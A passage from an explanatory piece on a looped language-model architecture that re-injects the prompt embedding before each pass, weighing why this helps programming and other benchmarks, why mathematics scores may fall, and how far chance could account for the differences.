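
On the other three benchmarks, scores changed by less than a point in both designs.

Before the first pass, injection is redundant because the state it adds to is $e$ itself. Later states contain no more information about the prompt than $e$ does, but they may contain less or hold it in a form that is harder to read. Suppose the new material added in each pass cuts the original representation's share of the state by a fifth. After seven passes, that share would be $0.8^7$, or 21% of its starting value. Adding $e$ again would then give the middle layers easy access to details such as the exact requirements of a programming problem.

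Huang and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, and most of the benchmarks that improved require the model to go back to details in the prompt. They suggest that mathematics scores fell because the repeated input pulls the state back towards the prompt when it should be moving on to intermediate results. They acknowledge that the experiments don't isolate either mechanism.

Unlike the model without injection, the model with injection also shrinks the existing state before each pass, because the formula keeps every coordinate of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This shrinking could explain the lower mathematics scores, since it would weaken intermediate results even if the model added nothing back. Training a model with $\alpha$ but without the $e$ term would separate the effect of shrinking the state from the effect of adding $e$.

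Some of the differences may be due to chance. The HumanEval+ gain is nine problems out of 164, the MATH-500 loss is 18 out of 500, and Huang and colleagues have not yet repeated the training with different random seeds. The improvements in programming, BBH, MMLU and DROP are more convincing because they appear in both designs, while the effect on school mathematics changes sign between them. Probing for details of the prompt after each pass, with and without injection, would show whether the information fades and whether the benchmarks that improve are those that depend on it.
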